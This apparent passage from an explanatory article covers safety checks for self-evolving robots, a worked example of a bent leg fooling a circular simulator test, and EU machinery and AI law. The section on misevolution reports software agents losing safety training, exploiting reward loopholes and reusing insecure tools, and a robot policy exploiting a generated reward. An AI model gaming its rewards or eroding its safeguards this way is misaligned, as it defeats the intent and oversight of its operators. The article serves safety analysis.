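4. Agreement with operator intent. The robot's goals must still be the ones its operators and users want, which matters most if the robot writes its own rewards.
5. Human control. People can pause the updating, return to a version known to work, and lock parts such as a tested walking controller.

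The size limit should depend on how uncertain the robot's predictions are. If someone fits a new gripper, the robot should at first make only small corrections to its grasping, and larger ones once it has experience with the new gripper.

An invented example shows why protected skills need a check of their own.

| Skill | Success before the update | Success after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 90% | 97% |
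| Carrying a box | 80% | 90% |
| Climbing stairs | 85% | 90% |
| Lowering itself safely after a fault | 95% | 80% |
| Average | 87.5% | 89.25% |

The average rises, although the robot now fails to lower itself safely one time in five. A robot with a bent leg has to forget what it knew about the straight one, but it is hard to make it do so without also forgetting how to lower itself.

The rule is also hard to apply because a loss of skill is hard to measure. With 20 trials of each version, a fall from 19 successes to 16 could easily be chance. Even if the true success rate stayed at 95%, a rule that rejected any measured decline in these tests would reject about a third of updates. A looser rule would reject fewer of them but would let some real losses through.

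Most of the five checks exist only in part.

| Check | What researchers have tried | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limited step size | Safety filters during training; a readable foothold planner outside the learned policy | A tested limit on updates that a deployed robot makes to itself |
| Testing in a model | Simulators and learned world models, in wide use for training | A gate that stays reliable as the body changes |
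| No loss of safety-critical skills | Nothing on humanoids that Nguyen and colleagues know of | The whole check |
| Agreement with intent | Learning from people's preferences | A check on goals that no person has read |
| Human control | Rule-checking software for AI agents without bodies | A version that checks a robot's updates |

The foothold planner helped a Unitree G1 cross a 20 cm wide beam 20 times without failing. By the earlier calculation for failure-free trials, 20 successes still allow a failure rate of up to about 14%. The planner also constrains where the robot steps, not how it may rewrite its policy. The rule-checking software, ShieldAgent, turns written safety policies into rules and checks another agent's actions against them. It found 90.1% of violations.

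Computing is another obstacle, because a robot would have to run the full cycle of proposing, simulating and validating updates for years within its limits on energy, heat and memory. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as an open problem. They also found no benchmark that tests whether a humanoid can improve from its own experience while both its surroundings and its body change.

### Misevolution and errors in the body model

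The evidence that self-made updates can go wrong comes mainly from software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) introduces the word "misevolution" for self-made changes with unforeseen or harmful results. The study examined changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. Agents gradually lost some of their safety training, exploited loopholes in their rewards after deployment, and created and reused insecure tools. Even agents built on leading models had these problems. Added instructions helped somewhat but fell far short of solving them.

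None of these agents had a body, so the study does not show how often a robot would misevolve. The closest case in robotics is Reflective Self-Adaptation, a method in which a model explains a robot's failure and turns the explanation into a new reward. Its designers kept a separate training signal based on successful attempts, because the policy could exploit the generated reward.

Nguyen and colleagues add a fifth route that only robots have, drift in the body model. The term covers two problems: a robot has failed to evolve if a joint wears and its body model stays the same, and it has evolved wrongly if it relearns the model from misleading data. In both cases the model is wrong about how the robot moves, and any check that relies on it becomes less reliable. According to the survey, current safeguards largely don't cover the body model.

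### A bent leg and a circular test

Suppose a four-legged delivery robot normally lifts each foot 5 cm, and the door sills in its building are 3 cm high. A collision bends one lower leg, so the foot hangs 4 cm lower when the knee folds and rises only 1 cm. The same collision tilts the camera that the robot uses to observe its legs, making the foot appear 2.5 cm higher than it is.

The robot detects that its predictions no longer match the images and retrains its self-model. The new model fits the images perfectly but puts the foot 1.5 cm lower than before, when it is actually 4 cm lower. The planner compensates by folding the knee further, far enough that an undamaged foot would rise 6.5 cm. The planner then tests the gait in a simulator that takes the robot's shape from the new self-model.

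| Where the new gait runs | Height of the foot | Clears a 3 cm sill |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with the factory body model | 6.5 cm | Yes |
| Simulator with the new self-model | 5.0 cm | Yes |
| Physical robot | 2.5 cm | No |

The update would pass the other automatic checks as well. If the size limit lets the model move the foot by up to 2 cm at a time, it would allow this wrong change of 1.5 cm but block the correct change of 4 cm. It also doesn't limit the total, because ten changes of 1.5 cm add up to 15 cm. If the robot tests its protected skills in the same simulator, it will find no loss. Its goal of delivering parcels has not changed, so that goal still matches what the operator wants.

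The test is circular because the self-model shapes both the gait and the simulator used to test it. An error in the self-model affects both, so the test misses it, and a million more simulated steps would give the same result. Using the factory model is no better, since it describes a leg that the robot no longer has.

Human control helps only if a person knows that something is wrong. Rolling the software back would make matters worse, because the old gait was known to work on a straight leg and lifts the bent foot by only 1 cm. It is safer to stop the robot until someone has examined it.

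An independent measurement would avoid the circularity. A technician could have the robot hold its foot at the top of a step and measure the height with a ruler. The foot would be at 2.5 cm instead of the predicted 5 cm, which would be enough to reject the update. Because the new model matches the images so well, the technician would also have reason to suspect the camera.

A touch sensor in the foot could do part of this without a technician. The robot would lower its raised foot until it touched the floor, then compare the distance travelled with the prediction. This is less independent than measuring with a ruler, because the software uses the body model to convert joint angles into distance. Either measurement covers only the postures tested, and another collision would make it out of date.

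### European rules for self-evolving machines

As of December 2026, a 2006 directive still governs machinery sold in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces it on 20 January 2027. The new regulation does not cover machinery designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, so many of the robots described so far would be exempt.

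The Machinery Regulation has two categories for machines that learn. The first is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The second is machinery with such systems built in, where the special procedure applies only to those systems. A safety function is one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk.

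For both categories, manufacturers must involve a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess products), as the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm. For some other risky machines, such as certain saws and presses, manufacturers can declare conformity themselves if they fully apply suitable standards.

The categories depend on what the learning system does. They would cover a system that stops the robot when a person comes close, but probably not one that learns a faster way to sort parcels. Whether they cover a self-model depends on which part of the robot uses it. It may not count if only the gait planner uses it, but if a safety filter uses it to calculate the distance to a person, it very likely plays a part in a safety function.

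"Self-evolving" is unclear, and it is not among the 38 terms defined in Article 3 of the regulation. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, thinks a system trained before delivery could count as self-evolving even if it no longer learns in use. Nguyen and colleagues would exclude such a system because it makes no lasting changes of its own. If Intertek is right, many more safety systems need an independent assessment, including networks with fixed weights.

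Official guidance may settle this. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm, the European Commission planned to publish its guide in the fourth quarter of 2026, and draft chapters dated 18 October were available. The *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026) from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery also include a sheet on the two categories.

The regulation's general safety requirements reach further than the two categories. For a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, the European Union sets these rules:

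- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from the intended evolution of its behaviour, if they are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale.
- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
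- Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year.

The rule against hazardous changes would cover the delivery robot's new gait, but the robot's own tests found no hazard. To comply, a manufacturer therefore needs evidence from outside the update process, such as the measurement of the foot. Where the state of the art does not allow manufacturers to meet every objective, the regulation requires them to come as close as possible.

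It also defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that creates or increases a risk and calls for new protective measures, but only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change. A robot that updates itself as designed would fall outside this definition. This makes the first risk assessment very important, because the manufacturer has to anticipate years of learning in it.

### The amended AI Act

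The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own requirements for high-risk systems. These would have applied directly to AI safety components in machinery, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery into a group of products to which only a few articles of the Act apply.

In return, the European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The monitoring and reporting rules are especially relevant to robots that change in use. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

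Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that lawmakers have left these safeguards "stranded at the roadside" until 2028. For machinery, the complaint about delay is only partly fair, because the same amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other regulated products to 2 August 2028, so the wait is not longer for machinery. The stronger objection is that the rules for other products are already written and will apply automatically, while those for machinery depend on the Commission finishing new ones in time. The Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving behaviour will apply from January 2027, before the new rules take effect.

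### International standards

Laws of this kind state aims, and engineers usually look to standards for the details. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has one part on the robot and another on the installation around it. It is more explicit than the previous edition about functional safety, which is whether protective functions, such as a speed limit or a protective stop, work when needed. A learned controller can fit into this approach if fixed safety functions can override it, but it is much harder to see how the approach would work if the safety functions themselves learn.

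In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues criticise robot-safety standards for assuming that behaviour is fixed and certified before use, and for giving no clear way to recertify a robot as it changes. They suggest translating the standards into rules that software could use to check each proposed update. That could work for a speed limit, but a rule about the distance to a person would again depend on the body model.

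ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have also published a technical report on AI in safety functions in general, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024). It divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first with existing functional-safety standards, the second needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for the third. A safety component that rewrites itself without limits would probably belong in the third class, while one that adjusts a single number within fixed bounds might belong in the first. The report offers only guidance, but a follow-up technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements.

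### Who is responsible for a change nobody made?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in "The responsibility gap" that learning machines undermine the usual way of assigning responsibility. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. The maker and operator of an ordinary machine can do both, because its rules stay as the maker set them.
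3. A learning machine changes its rules during use, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict its behaviour, even in principle.
4. Nobody therefore has enough knowledge and control to be responsible for what it does.
5. Society must give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

The usual reply is that makers and operators are answerable for choosing to deploy a machine that learns. This is an objection to the first premise, which sets a higher standard of knowledge than responsibility normally requires. A dog's owner cannot predict whom the dog will bite, but can know that it might bite someone and keep it on a lead. Nobody could have predicted that the delivery robot would catch its foot on a particular sill. But its maker could have foreseen that one collision might damage both a leg and a camera,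 and the maker still let the robot approve its own update. If the operator knew about the collision and sent the robot back into a busy corridor, that was a choice too.

The reply also weakens the third premise. A robot changes its rules by a method that people designed, within whatever limits they set. If they set no limits, that was their decision, and the resulting unpredictability is a poor excuse.

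Matthias's argument still has some force when everyone took reasonable care and the robot learned something harmful that nobody could have foreseen. Blaming the maker or the operator may then be unfair. But blame differs from liability, the duty to pay compensation, which the law can impose without fault. The European Union's new product liability directive, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes a product's ability to keep learning a factor in deciding whether it was defective.

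It is harder in practice to establish which decision led to an injury. Nguyen and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the manufacturer, the operator or "the evolution mechanism itself" should be held responsible. Blaming the mechanism would achieve little, because it cannot pay compensation or decide to take more care. Their call for a record of each change and a standard to judge it by is more convincing.

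The European Union's Machinery Regulation provides part of such a record. It requires data on safety decisions to be kept for one year and a log of uploaded safety-software versions for five. It is debatable whether a change that a robot makes to itself counts as an upload. A separate rule requires machines to collect evidence of modifications to their software, which should cover changes the robot makes itself, but it doesn't say how long the evidence must be kept. If a robot relearned its body model wrongly and injured someone 18 months later, the manufacturer might already have deleted the data on the safety decisions made at the time of the update.
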